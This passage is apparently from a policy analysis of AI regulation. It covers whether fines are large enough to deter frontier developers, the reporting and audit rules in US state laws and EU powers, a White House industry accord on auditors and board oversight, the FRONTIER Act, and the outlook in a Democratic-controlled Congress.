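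Even a $1.8 billion fine is too small to correct the largest gaps. The trillion-dollar company refused a $20 billion precaution because it would save only $5 billion. If the company were sure to be fined for skipping the precaution, the saving would rise to $6.8 billion, and the company would still refuse. But the same fine would easily be enough to make it run a $50 million test. A $1 million fine would not, unless the state could count many separate violations.

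These fines also fall on companies, so they barely affect the people in charge. An Anthropic founder who owns about 1.4 percent of the company would bear about $25 million of a $1.8 billion fine, or about 0.13 percent of a $20 billion fortune. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, which could hurt much more. If the imaginary developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that market would cost it $12 billion a year.

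The American laws therefore matter mainly for the information they produce. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. But these deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a foreign health database might not count.

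Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which could give the public better information than a company's own account. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct, which would give auditors more to lose from a dishonest report. It would not stop companies from choosing their auditors.

The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common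 auditor nor specifies how to test a model. Each company could therefore hire a different auditor, and the auditors could use different methods.

The companies now have deadlines but face no penalties for missing them. They agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no statute gives the force any authority.

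The accord could still increase companies' losses in court. Voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If outside audits became normal, a victim could argue that a developer without one had been negligent, but a developer with a friendly auditor could use the same standard in its defence.

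The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is the bill in Congress most likely to do this. Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

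Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto.
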